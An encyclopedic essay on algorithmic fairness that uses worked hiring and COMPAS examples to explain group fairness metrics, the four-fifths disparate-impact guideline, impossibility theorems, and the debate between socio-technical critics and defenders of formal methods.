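# Socio-technical accounts of algorithmic fairness: data, design choices and accountability

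## What algorithmic fairness means and where the system ends

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions that people make with the help of software treat individuals and groups justly. These decisions usually have winners and losers, such as who is hired, who gets a loan and which prisoner is released early. Computer scientists have mostly used the term in a narrower, technical sense. They choose a formula that compares a system's results across groups, measure the gap, and adjust the data or the model until the gap shrinks. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, reviewed 310 articles and argued for a wider meaning, under which fairness is a property of "whole decision processes that involve algorithms", including the organisational steps around the code. Such wider accounts are called socio-technical.

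Concern about algorithmic bias is older than machine learning. Abeba Birhane's entry on the subject in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces this concern to Joseph Weizenbaum, who developed an early computer system for the Bank of America in the 1950s and came to think that computerised banking helped large institutions entrench existing hierarchies. The general public became aware of it much later, through investigations such as ProPublica's 2016 report on software for predicting reoffending.

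### A job-screening example

Suppose a retail chain wants to hire shift supervisors and receives 400 applications, 200 each from people in groups A and B. It buys screening software from a vendor, which builds a model from the records of the chain's past employees. The records contain *features*, the facts that the model takes as inputs, such as years of experience, qualifications, a test result and gaps in employment. They also contain a *target variable*, or label, which is the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. The chain wants good supervisors, but no database records that quality directly, so the vendor uses "stayed a year and received a high rating from a manager". This is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for something else, and because it includes managers' ratings, the model also learns the managers' rating habits.

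The model uses an applicant's features to calculate a *score*, here a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of a high rating. To turn scores into decisions, the chain has to set a *threshold*, say 0.6, and invite everyone above it to the next stage. Its choice of threshold may depend more on how many interviews its managers have time for than on anything about the applicants.

The screen can go wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is an applicant who advances but would not have earned the high rating. A *false negative* is an applicant whom the chain turns away but who would have earned it. In hiring, the false negative hurts the applicant and the false positive costs the employer; in predicting crime it is the false positive that may keep a harmless person in prison. The chain will also learn about the two errors very unequally. It meets its false positives at work within the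 year, whereas it never employs the people it rejected and so has no record of how they would have done. Only an invented example can supply the whole table:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would do well, advances (true positive) | 80 | 40 |
| Would do well, rejected (false negative) | 20 | 10 |
| Would not do well, advances (false positive) | 20 | 30 |
| Would not do well, rejected (true negative) | 80 | 120 |
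| All applicants | 200 | 200 |

### Three families of fairness metric

A fairness metric is a formula that compares a system's decisions or errors across groups. Let Y = 1 if an applicant would earn the high rating and Y = 0 otherwise. Let Ŷ = 1 if the applicant advances and Ŷ = 0 if the chain rejects the application, and let G be the applicant's group. The vertical bar means "given".

*Equal selection rates*, which researchers also call statistical or demographic parity, require that the same share of each group advance:

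P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The chain advances 100 of 200 people in group A, or 50%, and 70 of 200 in group B, or 35%. The screen fails.

*Equal error rates* require the screen to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by everyone who would not do well, and the false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by everyone who would:

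P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = B)

The false positive rate is 20% for both group A (20 out of 100) and group B (30 out of 150). The false negative rate is also 20% for both group A (20 out of 100) and group B (10 out of 50), so the screen is fair by this standard.

*Equal predictive value* requires that an invitation mean the same thing whoever receives it. Of those who advance, the same share in each group should turn out well:

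P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

The shares are 80 out of 100 in group A and 40 out of 70, about 57%, in group B. The screen fails again.

The verdicts differ because the two groups have different base rates. Half of group A would earn the high rating, compared with a quarter of group B. Dolata and colleagues note that no system can satisfy all such definitions at once, and that designers have little guidance in choosing among them.

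The base rates themselves may be wrong, because every formula that contains Y relies on the label being correct. Suppose that managers underrate people in group B, and that 30 of the 120 people in the "true negative" cell would in fact have made good supervisors. The real false negative rate for group B is then 40 out of 80, or 50%, but the vendor's figures still show 20%, and no further calculation on the same records would reveal the error.

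Other definitions compare individuals. *Individual fairness* requires similar people to receive similar decisions, so someone must decide what counts as similar, such as whether an applicant with a two-year career gap is like one without. To compute group metrics, an organisation must know who belongs to which group, and Dolata and colleagues point out that collecting this information may be illegal. An organisation can also meet a metric without helping anyone. For example, the chain could equalise its selection rates by rejecting 30 more people from group A. Birhane describes this pattern, in which a fairness method makes the better-off group worse off, and a counter-proposal called "levelling up", which sets minimum standards for every group.

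### Disparate impact and the four-fifths guideline

US employment law has its own terms for these problems, many of them older than the metrics. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Disparate treatment* is intentional discrimination, as when the chain instructs its vendor to mark down group B. *Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if no one intended it.

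The Supreme Court read this second idea into the law in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The power company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department, sets out the three steps of a modern case. First, the worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

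In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, set a working threshold for this gap in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact when it is below four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group (EEOC, 2024). The first rate divided by the second is the *impact ratio*. The EEOC's *Assessing Adverse Impact in Software, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applies it to a personality test scored by an algorithm. In that example, 48 of 80 White applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants advance, so the rates are 60% and 30% and the impact ratio is 0.5. For the retail chain the ratio is 35% divided by 50%, or 0.7, which is also below the 0.8 threshold.

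The EEOC called the four-fifths test a rule of thumb, and neither passing nor failing it proves whether an employer discriminated illegally. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a special recruiting drive made the pool of applicants unusual.

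The guidelines' legality is also disputed. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that they are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent, and so press employers to take race into account. It reads disparate-impact law as reaching only practices that point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, takes the opposite view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that it is as reasonable to ask of a machine as of a paper test whether it measures what the job requires. The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC nonetheless plans to rescind its interpretive portions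 of the guidelines, with a projected effective date of January 2027, the National Law Review reported in an account of the agency's agenda. Whatever happens to the rule, the 0.8 threshold is still useful for illustrating a point about arithmetic.

### Where the system ends

Suppose the chain replaces its screen with a better one, and hiring now has three stages: the software screen, a timed online test, and an interview with a store manager. Each group starts with 1,000 applicants, and at each stage group B's selection rate is nine-tenths of group A's.

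| Stage | Group A: rate | Group A: remaining | Group B: rate | Group B: remaining | Impact ratio of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software screen | 50% | 500 | 45% | 450 | 0.9 |
| Online test | 60% | 300 | 54% | 243 | 0.9 |
| Interview | 40% | 120 | 36% | about 87 | 0.9 |

Each of the three stages has an impact ratio of 0.9, which comfortably passes the four-fifths test. The whole process fails the test because it selects 12% of group A and about 8.75% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. A person's chance of getting through is the product of the chances at each stage among those who reached it, so the ratios also multiply, whatever the particular percentages. With a ratio of 0.95 per stage, the overall ratio drops below 0.8 at the fifth stage.

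The reverse can also happen. If group B passes the screen at 0.7 times group A's rate and the interview at 1.2 times, with no gap in the test, the overall ratio is 0.84. An audit of the software alone would flag this process even though its final result passes. The example shows only that both patterns are arithmetically possible, not how often either occurs among real employers. Still, we can't say whether a system passes until someone has specified which steps belong to it.

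The EEOC guidelines were written with this problem in mind. Agencies look first at the total selection process. If it shows no adverse impact, they usually leave the components alone; if it does, they examine each one. In the three-stage example, they would find three components at 0.9, none clearly responsible for the disparity. The vendor can truthfully report that its product passes, and so can whoever supplied the test. But a worker who sues ordinarily has to isolate the particular practice that caused the disparity.

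*A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, by Chen and Metcalf, traces the idea that people and machinery form one unit to coal mining. After the Second World War, a group of British sociologists founded the Tavistock Institute. One of their first clients was a mine owner whose new large-scale machines should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns were offsetting the gains. The researchers found that the miners had worked in small, stable teams paid by the weight of coal they dug, and that this arrangement had been the source of their pride and rivalries. The machines needed many workers at once and hid each team's contribution. The researchers concluded that, to restore output, the owner had to treat the equipment and the mine's social order as a single "socio-technical system".

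The term "socio-technical" now covers the people, organisations, rules and technology that together produce an outcome. Chen and Metcalf complain that officials and companies often leave it undefined, and that some technologists use it to dismiss problems they don't want to take responsibility for. They treat it as a method of observation that complements technical analysis, not as a synonym for "ethical".

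If the system includes everything that ever affected an applicant, even schools and housing, however, it becomes very hard to test any claim about it or to say who should change what. A more workable unit is the *decision process*, meaning the full sequence of steps, human and automated, from collecting data to the decision a person receives. For the retail chain, this includes the managers' old ratings, the vendor's choice of label, the threshold and the interview. It excludes applicants' schooling, although the data reflect its effects. People who never applied are a borderline case because selection rates don't count them. The guidelines' exception for employers who discourage applicants is a small step towards including them.

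### Sources of bias and three separate claims

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three categories according to where it enters, which Birhane summarises in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. *Pre-existing* bias comes from social institutions and practices, as when the store managers underrate group B. *Technical* bias comes from technical constraints. If the chain's software displays twenty names per page and breaks ties alphabetically, and busy recruiters read only the first page, applicants whose surnames start late in the alphabet are at a disadvantage, as is any ethnic group in which such names are common. *Emergent* bias appears when the system is in use. If the chain opens stores in a region with many immigrants, the model might score their foreign qualifications as missing because its training data included none.

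The categories overlap in practice. The managers' prejudice is pre-existing, but it affects the applicant only because the vendor chose their ratings as the label. Birhane resists the slogan "bias in, bias out", which puts all the blame on data, and lists ways in which training and evaluation also add bias. Suppose a model counts all errors equally and is trained on 900 records from group A and 100 from group B. Raising accuracy by one percentage point in group A removes nine errors, while raising it by five points in group B removes only five, so a developer who minimises total errors will favour group A even without prejudice.

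Socio-technical accounts of algorithmic fairness combine three claims. The *conceptual* claim is that nobody can settle whether a decision is fair by examining the algorithm alone. The *causal* claim is that choices about data and design help produce unequal outcomes. The *accountability* claim is that outsiders can make identifiable developers and organisations answer for those choices. Accountability here means that an actor must explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

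Writers often treat these claims as one, but each can be true without the others. If the vendor halved the gap between groups by choosing a different label, that would support the causal claim, but a critic could still maintain that fairness consists only of applying the right formula to the right label. Fairness might also be a property of the whole process even if every reasonable design gave much the same result at this chain. Responsibility can also be separate from causation. The EEOC advised in 2023 that an employer may be liable for a discriminatory test that an outside vendor developed, so the chain could be held responsible for a label it did not choose.

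The step from a wide boundary to wide responsibility needs scrutiny. Chen and Metcalf hold that treating technology and society as one unit makes developers, deployers (the organisations that use a system to make decisions) and regulators accountable for how machines reshape social life, which is a view about who ought to answer for those effects. In the three-stage example, a wide boundary reveals the harm but also spreads responsibility for it across a vendor, a test supplier and several dozen store managers, each of whom can point to a ratio of 0.9.

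## Theoretical arguments that fairness cannot be settled inside the algorithm

The claim that nobody can settle whether a decision is fair by examining the algorithm alone rests mostly on theory. Much of that theory grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Courts in Florida and Wisconsin have used its scores when setting bail or sentencing.

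### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* accused the risk-scoring program of bias against Black defendants. ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for over 7,000 people arrested in 2013 and 2014, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White defendants had received a higher-risk label. But among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of White defendants had received a lower-risk label. The 137 questions used to produce the scores did not include one about race.

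COMPAS's developer, Northpointe (now equivant), rejected the accusation, arguing in its *Response to ProPublica* that the journalists had relied on statistics that ignore the groups' different base rates. The company preferred *predictive parity*, a standard that COMPAS met. This is another name for the equal predictive value in the job-screening example, and it requires that a high-risk rating be equally likely to be correct whatever the defendant's race.

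Both sides had calculated correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, re-examined 6,150 of the defendants and found that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity at any high-risk cut-off of 4 or more, but that its error rates differ between the groups across the range of cut-offs. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later showed that a processing error had inflated the reoffending rate in the journalists' data, but this had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

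### Why no score could satisfy both sides

Chouldechova's explanation is an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction about any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate (the share who reoffend). PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, where a "positive" now means a flag for reoffending.

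The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have base rates of 50% and 20%, and a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both.

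| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend, flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Reoffend, not flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Do not reoffend, flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Do not reoffend, total | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group 1 as in group 2.

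In Chouldechova's COMPAS sample, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Putting these into the identity with ProPublica's error rates gives predictive values of about 63% and 59%. The false positive and false negative rates could not both match across the two groups, because the predictive values were so close and the base rates so far apart.

A designer can choose which equality to give up, but every choice has a drawback. If the designer of the invented tool keeps the PPV at 0.7 and lowers group 1's false positive rate to 7.5%, the tool must miss 82.5% of that group's reoffenders. Chouldechova calculated that a similar correction to COMPAS would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70%. The designer could instead equalise both kinds of error by flagging another 180 harmless people in group 2, which would help nobody and cut that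 group's PPV to 37%. Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be best to let predictive values differ, for example by setting a separate cut-off for each group. With separate cut-offs, however, the court would treat two people with the same score differently because of their race.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They set three conditions. *Calibration within groups* requires that 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. *Balance for the positive class* requires that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and *balance for the negative class* requires the same for people who do not.

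The core of the proof is short. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so both groups must satisfy

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

If the two groups have different values of p, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so the score is never wrong. The three conditions can therefore hold together only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can approximately satisfy all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

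### What the theorem leaves undecided

Neither result establishes which criterion a court should drop. Kleinberg and colleagues say they make no recommendation, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

Chouldechova also shows that the effect of a flag depends on how an institution uses it. Suppose everyone with a flag receives the longest permitted sentence, tmax, and everyone else the shortest, tmin. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in sentence between the groups is (tmax − tmin) × (FPR₁ − FPR₂). If tmax is twelve months and tmin is zero, the invented tool gives these people sentences that are 2.7 months longer on average in group 1 than in group 2. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help. If a flag brings a place on a treatment programme, the same gap in false positive rates gives group 1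 more services, so the score alone cannot show whether the gap is a burden or a benefit.

The identity also takes the base rates as given. But courts record only arrests or convictions, and US police cleared just 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI figures that Chouldechova cites. If police catch offenders from one group more often, part of the gap between the 50% and 20% base rates reflects policing rather than offending.

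The theorem supports socio-technical accounts less strongly than it may seem to. It covers any method of assigning risk, including a panel of judges with no computer, so widening the analysis beyond the algorithm does not remove the conflict. It also does not rule out a single correct formula that a philosopher could work out and engineers could implement. Critics needed a different kind of argument to show that no formula for the algorithm could be enough.

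### Five traps of abstraction

The best-known argument that fairness cannot be settled inside the algorithm comes from Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Computer scientists learn to treat a component as a black box, described only by its inputs and outputs. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of systems such as employment and criminal justice, so attributing it to a tool inside such a system is an "abstraction error". They describe five forms of this error.

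The *framing trap* is presenting a guarantee about part of a system as a guarantee about the whole. A pretrial risk tool outputs the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime, but the defendant is affected by the judge's decision to order release, bail or detention. A vendor may promise that, at certain thresholds, racial disparity will stay below some limit, but a judge who follows the score only sometimes is in effect using a different threshold, to which the promise does not apply. If the judge's departures are themselves biased, the promise may be worthless. Suppose the tool recommends detention for 30% of each of two groups, and the judge accepts every recommendation for one group but releases half of the flagged defendants in the other. The detention rates are then 30% and 15%, although the tool recommended detention at the same rate for both groups. The remedy,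 which Selbst and colleagues borrow from the sociologist John Law, is "heterogeneous engineering", in which designers study people and machinery together and include the judge's likely response in what they model and measure.

Programmers prize code that works anywhere, and this leads to the *portability trap*. Predicting loan default and predicting reoffending look like the same problem when both are described as "binary classification", and some researchers have built a "fair wrapper" to put around any classifier. Every such method relies on assumptions, such as that the recorded data are close to the facts that matter. These assumptions may hold in a hiring office but not in a court, or may vary in accuracy from one county's court to the next. Selbst and colleagues compare this with light bulbs and generators that French engineers designed for West Africa, which failed there because the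 designers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity. A designer can reduce the risk by writing down who should use a tool and for what, and by treating any off-the-shelf "fair" algorithm as unproven in a new setting.

The *formalism trap* concerns mathematical definitions of fairness. An employer who fires a worker because of her race breaks the law, while one who fires her for another reason may not, and a metric that compares outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases. The four-fifths guideline also loses its legal meaning when programmers adopt it as a definition of disparate impact, because in law it only opens an inquiry into whether a practice is job-related and whether alternatives exist. Fairness also depends on context, since a false positive in a résumé screen leads to an extra interview, while one in a bail hearing can keep someone in jail.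 Citizens disagree about what fairness requires, so anyone who writes one version into code takes a side. Selbst and colleagues want designers to keep using mathematics, but to ask whose problem a given definition solves and to keep the question open to people with less influence. In a court, this could mean using an interpretable model and giving defence lawyers a formal procedure for challenging a score.

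A tool can also change the setting it enters, and designers who ignore this fall into the *ripple effect trap*. Judges who see a risk score before they decide may defer to it, resent it or come to understand their own role differently. Because the score measures dangerousness, using it in sentencing can put incapacitation ahead of rehabilitation and the other purposes of punishment, which have no score. Defendants may adapt too. COMPAS includes questions about friends who have been arrested, and anyone who learns that an honest answer can raise their score has a reason to lie. If enough people lie, the model no longer fits the answers it receives. The suggested remedy is to run pilot studies and work through "what if" scenarios, such as the election of a government willing to jail more people using a tool meant to reduce jail populations.

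Designers fall into the *solutionism trap* when they start with the technology and so never consider doing without it. Before building a pretrial tool, Selbst and colleagues would compare it with the existing human process and with policies that make prediction unnecessary, such as a presumption of release for people charged with non-violent crimes. They advise designers to work through the traps in reverse order, starting with this one.

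The five traps differ in strength. The framing trap is nearly a matter of logic, since a guarantee about an input does not carry over to an outcome that also depends on something else. The portability and ripple effect traps are predictions about what tends to happen, and they could be false in a particular case. For example, a tool might move between two similar courts without harm. How far judges depart from scores is also a question for field studies rather than theory.

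### Fairness as a category error

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) distinguishes two readings of the question whether algorithms can be fair. If the question is about the statistical properties of a piece of software, the answer has little bearing on what happens to people. If it is about the whole system that makes decisions, nobody can answer it by studying the software.

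Narayanan points out that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS scores, people could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they have not committed. On one view, this practice fails to respect defendants as responsible agents. Defendants may also be unable to understand or challenge their scores. A fairness metric compares defendants with one another, so it cannot measure what the state owes each of them.

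Narayanan would instead ask how people should design "algorithmic bureaucracies". He uses "bureaucracy" to mean any hierarchical organisation, public or private, in which senior officials set policy and front-line staff apply it. Officials in a traditional bureaucracy rarely agree on their values in advance. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators choose between concrete policies and learn what they value from those choices. Machine learning does not allow this, because someone must give the software an explicit objective at the start. Developers may end up choosing that objective, although they have no authority to do so, and may pick whatever is technically convenient. Narayanan argues that the move to algorithms in allocating organs for transplant has put utilitarian considerations above all others without much public debate.

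A model of the software also leaves out front-line discretion. A former Facebook moderator recalled a post that showed a Black child among a White family, under a caption about how every home needs a pet. Her manager would not agree to remove it, apparently because no rule covered an insult that arose only from the combination of picture and caption. Organisations usually give staff some latitude in such cases, and how staff use it affects who benefits from an algorithm.

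Narayanan objects that vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, yet he knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. He has called tools that score candidates' videos elaborate random number generators. One of them, Retorio, gave a candidate a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses to the video.

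The retail chain in the earlier example shows why an audit might miss this. Its screen advanced 170 of 400 applicants, and 120 of those 170 would do well. A lottery that advanced 85 people from each group would pick only about 64 who would do well. Yet it would pass two of the three families of metric, because selection rates would be equal, giving an impact ratio of 1, and each kind of error would be equally common in both groups. It would fail on predictive value, since 50% of those advanced from one group would do well, against 25% from the other, but it would pass that too if the groups had equal base rates. US law may make this problem easier to overlook, because an employer need not justify even a useless test until a worker has shown a disparity.

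It is harder to establish whether audits distract from such failures. Narayanan calls such software a bandage over broken hiring practices, and algorithmic fairness "a bandage for a bandage". He admits that it is unclear whether pressure for fairness makes injustice worse or merely fails to reduce it, and that researchers would struggle to test this. His own examples include some successes. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener after discovering a gender bias, and Facebook changed how it targets advertisements.

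### Decisions in an unequal society

Other critics accept that a metric may describe a decision accurately but object to that decision's place in an unjust society. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, distinguishes formal from substantive algorithmic fairness. Formal fairness concerns a single decision point, such as when a judge orders detention. Substantive fairness also covers the social hierarchies that gave the groups different base rates and the harm the decision does to people who are already disadvantaged. Green argues that the impossibility results look like a dead end only to someone who confines the analysis to the decision point. Reformers can address the conditions that make the groups differ or reduce the stakes of the decision.

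If a flag in the worked example led to a text message about the next court date instead of jail, the false positive rates would still be 30% and 7.5% and the theorem would still hold, but a wrongly flagged person would suffer almost no harm. Green's proposal therefore makes the trade-off matter less without removing it. It also requires changes that the developer of a risk tool can't make, because legislatures and courts control bail.

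Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-Ideal Perspective*, apply a distinction from political philosophy. In *ideal theory*, philosophers describe a perfectly just society and judge the real one by its distance from that model. In *non-ideal theory*, they start with actual injustices and ask what would reduce them. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that much work on fair machine learning is a small-scale version of ideal theory: researchers assume that some quantity would be equal in a just world, measure the gap, and minimise it. This can hide injustices that the chosen quantity does not capture. It also gives poor guidance about remedies, since the retail chain can close its gap by rejecting 30 more people from group A. It does not indicate who should act, either. If group B has weaker qualifications because of worse schools, the metric is the same whether the duty to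 respond lies with the chain, the vendor or the education authority.

A defender of ideal theory can answer that reformers need some idea of justice to know whether a change is an improvement. That is fair, but an idea that helps people judge a policy is different from a formula that a program minimises.

### Defences of formal methods

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that human decision-makers are opaque too. People accused of discrimination may lie or may not know their own motives. With software, an investigator can change one fact about an applicant and see whether the result changes, which is impossible with a manager. The investigator can also separate two programs that critics often conflate. The *trainer* uses past data and an objective to produce a *screener*, which scores applicants. If the screener favours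 men, the cause may lie in the objective, the inputs, the training data or differences between applicants that arose before they applied. The investigator can check each explanation separately.

Their argument also counts against simple bans on using group membership. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for one racial group, for example, only a program with access to race can learn that students from that group earn better college grades than their letters suggest, and correct for it.

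Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues make their defence conditional on a law requiring organisations to keep the training data and every other component for inspection. They warn that without safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect. Northpointe kept the details of its calculations secret in 2016, so defendants could not run such tests. Kleinberg and colleagues also attribute the danger to the people who choose the outcome, the inputs and the training sample. They therefore agree with the causal claim of socio-technical accounts, but they dispute the pessimism because they think software makes the wider process easier to examine.

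A more technical defence starts with the flaws in the metrics. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, examine three popular definitions of fairness and find that each can harm the people it is meant to protect. *Anti-classification* forbids the use of protected traits such as sex or race. But women typically go on to commit fewer violent crimes than men with comparable records, so a sex-blind score overstates women's risk and may lead to harsher treatment. *Calibration* is desirable but easy to abuse. If half the residents of a district have a 5% risk of defaulting on a loan and half have a 35% risk, a bank that looks only at addresses gives everyone a score of 20%. The score is calibrated, because 20% do default. But if the bank lends only to people who score below 15%, it rejects everyone in the district, including those with a 5% risk. Banks once used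 this method, known as redlining, to exclude minority applicants.

They object to *classification parity*, which includes equal error rates, because these rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on how its members are treated. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, makes a similar point with a thought experiment about coins. Each person holds a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and waits in one of two rooms. A predictor reads each label and forecasts heads when the chance is above one half. It ignores the rooms, uses all the relevant information and seems perfectly fair.

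In a version with round numbers, each room holds 100 people, each with a coin. In room A, 80 coins have an 80% chance of heads and 20 have a 20% chance, and in room B the numbers are reversed. The predictor forecasts heads for every coin with an 80% chance. On average, 32 coins in room A land tails, and the predictor wrongly forecasts heads for 16 of them, a false positive rate of 50%. In room B, 68 land tails and it is wrong about 4, a rate of about 6%. The rates differ even though nobody has treated room A badly. Hedden concludes that, of the standard statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness.

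Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, setting a single threshold for acceptable risk, and treating everyone on the same side of it alike. This is attractive wherever the score measures the right thing. But they acknowledge that police arrest Black and White people at different rates for the same minor offences, and that this problem has no easy solution. They also accept that a single threshold may be wrong where decisions have wider effects, such as when a diverse student body benefits every student.

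The coin example leaves out the main difficulty in practice, because each coin has its true chance printed on it. Corbett-Davies and Goel define a person's true risk as the probability of the outcome *given the recorded facts*, so it depends on what someone chose to record. In the redlining example, a reliable borrower's risk is 20% when the file contains an address and 5% once it also contains an income. Someone had to decide what went into the file, what to predict and where to set the threshold. Critics such as Selbst and Narayanan are mainly concerned with those decisions, whereas Hedden asks whether a predictor is fair once they have been made, so both could be right.

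### Insufficient or irrelevant

Critics of fairness metrics may mean that the metrics are insufficient or that they are irrelevant, which are very different criticisms. If the scale used to weigh a boxer's opponent reads two kilograms light, the boxer can object to the scale without a theory of the whole sport, but he needs to know the rules about weight classes to work out how the error affected him. A faulty instrument is therefore relevant evidence, even though fairness is a property of the whole contest.

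The arguments about framing and formalism show that a good result on a metric does not guarantee a fair outcome, and that a bad result needs interpretation. They do not show that an auditor learns nothing from a false positive rate of 44.9% beside one of 23.5%. Narayanan accepts this, despite his title. He regards equal error rates as meaningful and describes metrics as "at best diagnostics", which may reveal a discriminatory system but should not act as constraints for designers to satisfy. Hedden, who defends statistical prediction, makes the strongest case against some popular metrics. He comes closer to treating error rates as irrelevant to fairness, because his coin example is meant to show that they can be unequal where there is no unfairness at all. Even if he is right, unequal rates are a reason to investigate, since they may also come from a bad label or a careless choice of inputs.

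Critics can also exaggerate how narrow the technical field is. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compares 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 papers from the human sciences. All 45 reviews define fairness by how results are distributed, and 19 treat it as a formal property of the system. But 19 also define it by how people reach decisions, requiring a process that is impartial, consistent and respectful. The contrast between the disciplines is partly due to the study's method, because one reason for including a human-science paper was that it criticised engineers' approaches.

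### What engineers can do with a wider boundary

Selbst and colleagues address the objection that engineers can do nothing about fairness if it belongs to all of society. They concede that designing for every social contingency is impossible and that including everyone who interacts with a tool would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They propose drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social element, and stating which parts a fairness guarantee covers. For a pretrial tool, the boundary could include the score and the judge's response to it. An engineer can then test a specific claim, for example that detention rates will stay within some limit if judges override the tool as often as they did in a pilot.

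This compromise answers the complaint that there is nothing to do, but it doesn't establish which social element to include. A vendor could include the judge and ignore the police whose arrests supply the labels. The boundary can also be too social. Dolata and colleagues warn that reformers who neglect the software may propose remedies that do not fit the algorithms already in use.

Some recent technical work accepts part of the critics' argument. Ferrara's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, keeps fairness metrics but objects to reading them as exact numbers. The retail chain's selection rates of 50% and 35% show why. If the screen treated both groups alike, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time with 200 applicants in each group, but roughly 40% of the time with 20 in each. Ferrara replaces fixed thresholds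 with statistical tests that adapt to group size, and identifies groups too small for an audit to reach any conclusion.

Ferrara also addresses a case that outcome metrics miss, in which a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two biases cancel out in the totals. The thesis proposes training a second program to predict each person's group from the explanations of the model's decisions. If it predicts better than chance, the model bases its decisions on different factors for different groups. Such methods let auditors examine part of the decision process and can show that a disparity is real, but people still have to decide whether it is unjust.

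The boundary problem is most severe for large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Narayanan's chapter does not cover generative systems, but *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2025) argues that none of the standard technical frameworks can certify such a model as fair. Some frameworks do not logically extend to a system without a fixed task. Others would require developers to check an unmanageable number of combinations of populations, uses and sensitive traits. A chatbot that drafts letters, explains medical results and writes code has no single equivalent of a hiring screen's applicants, selection rate or outcome.

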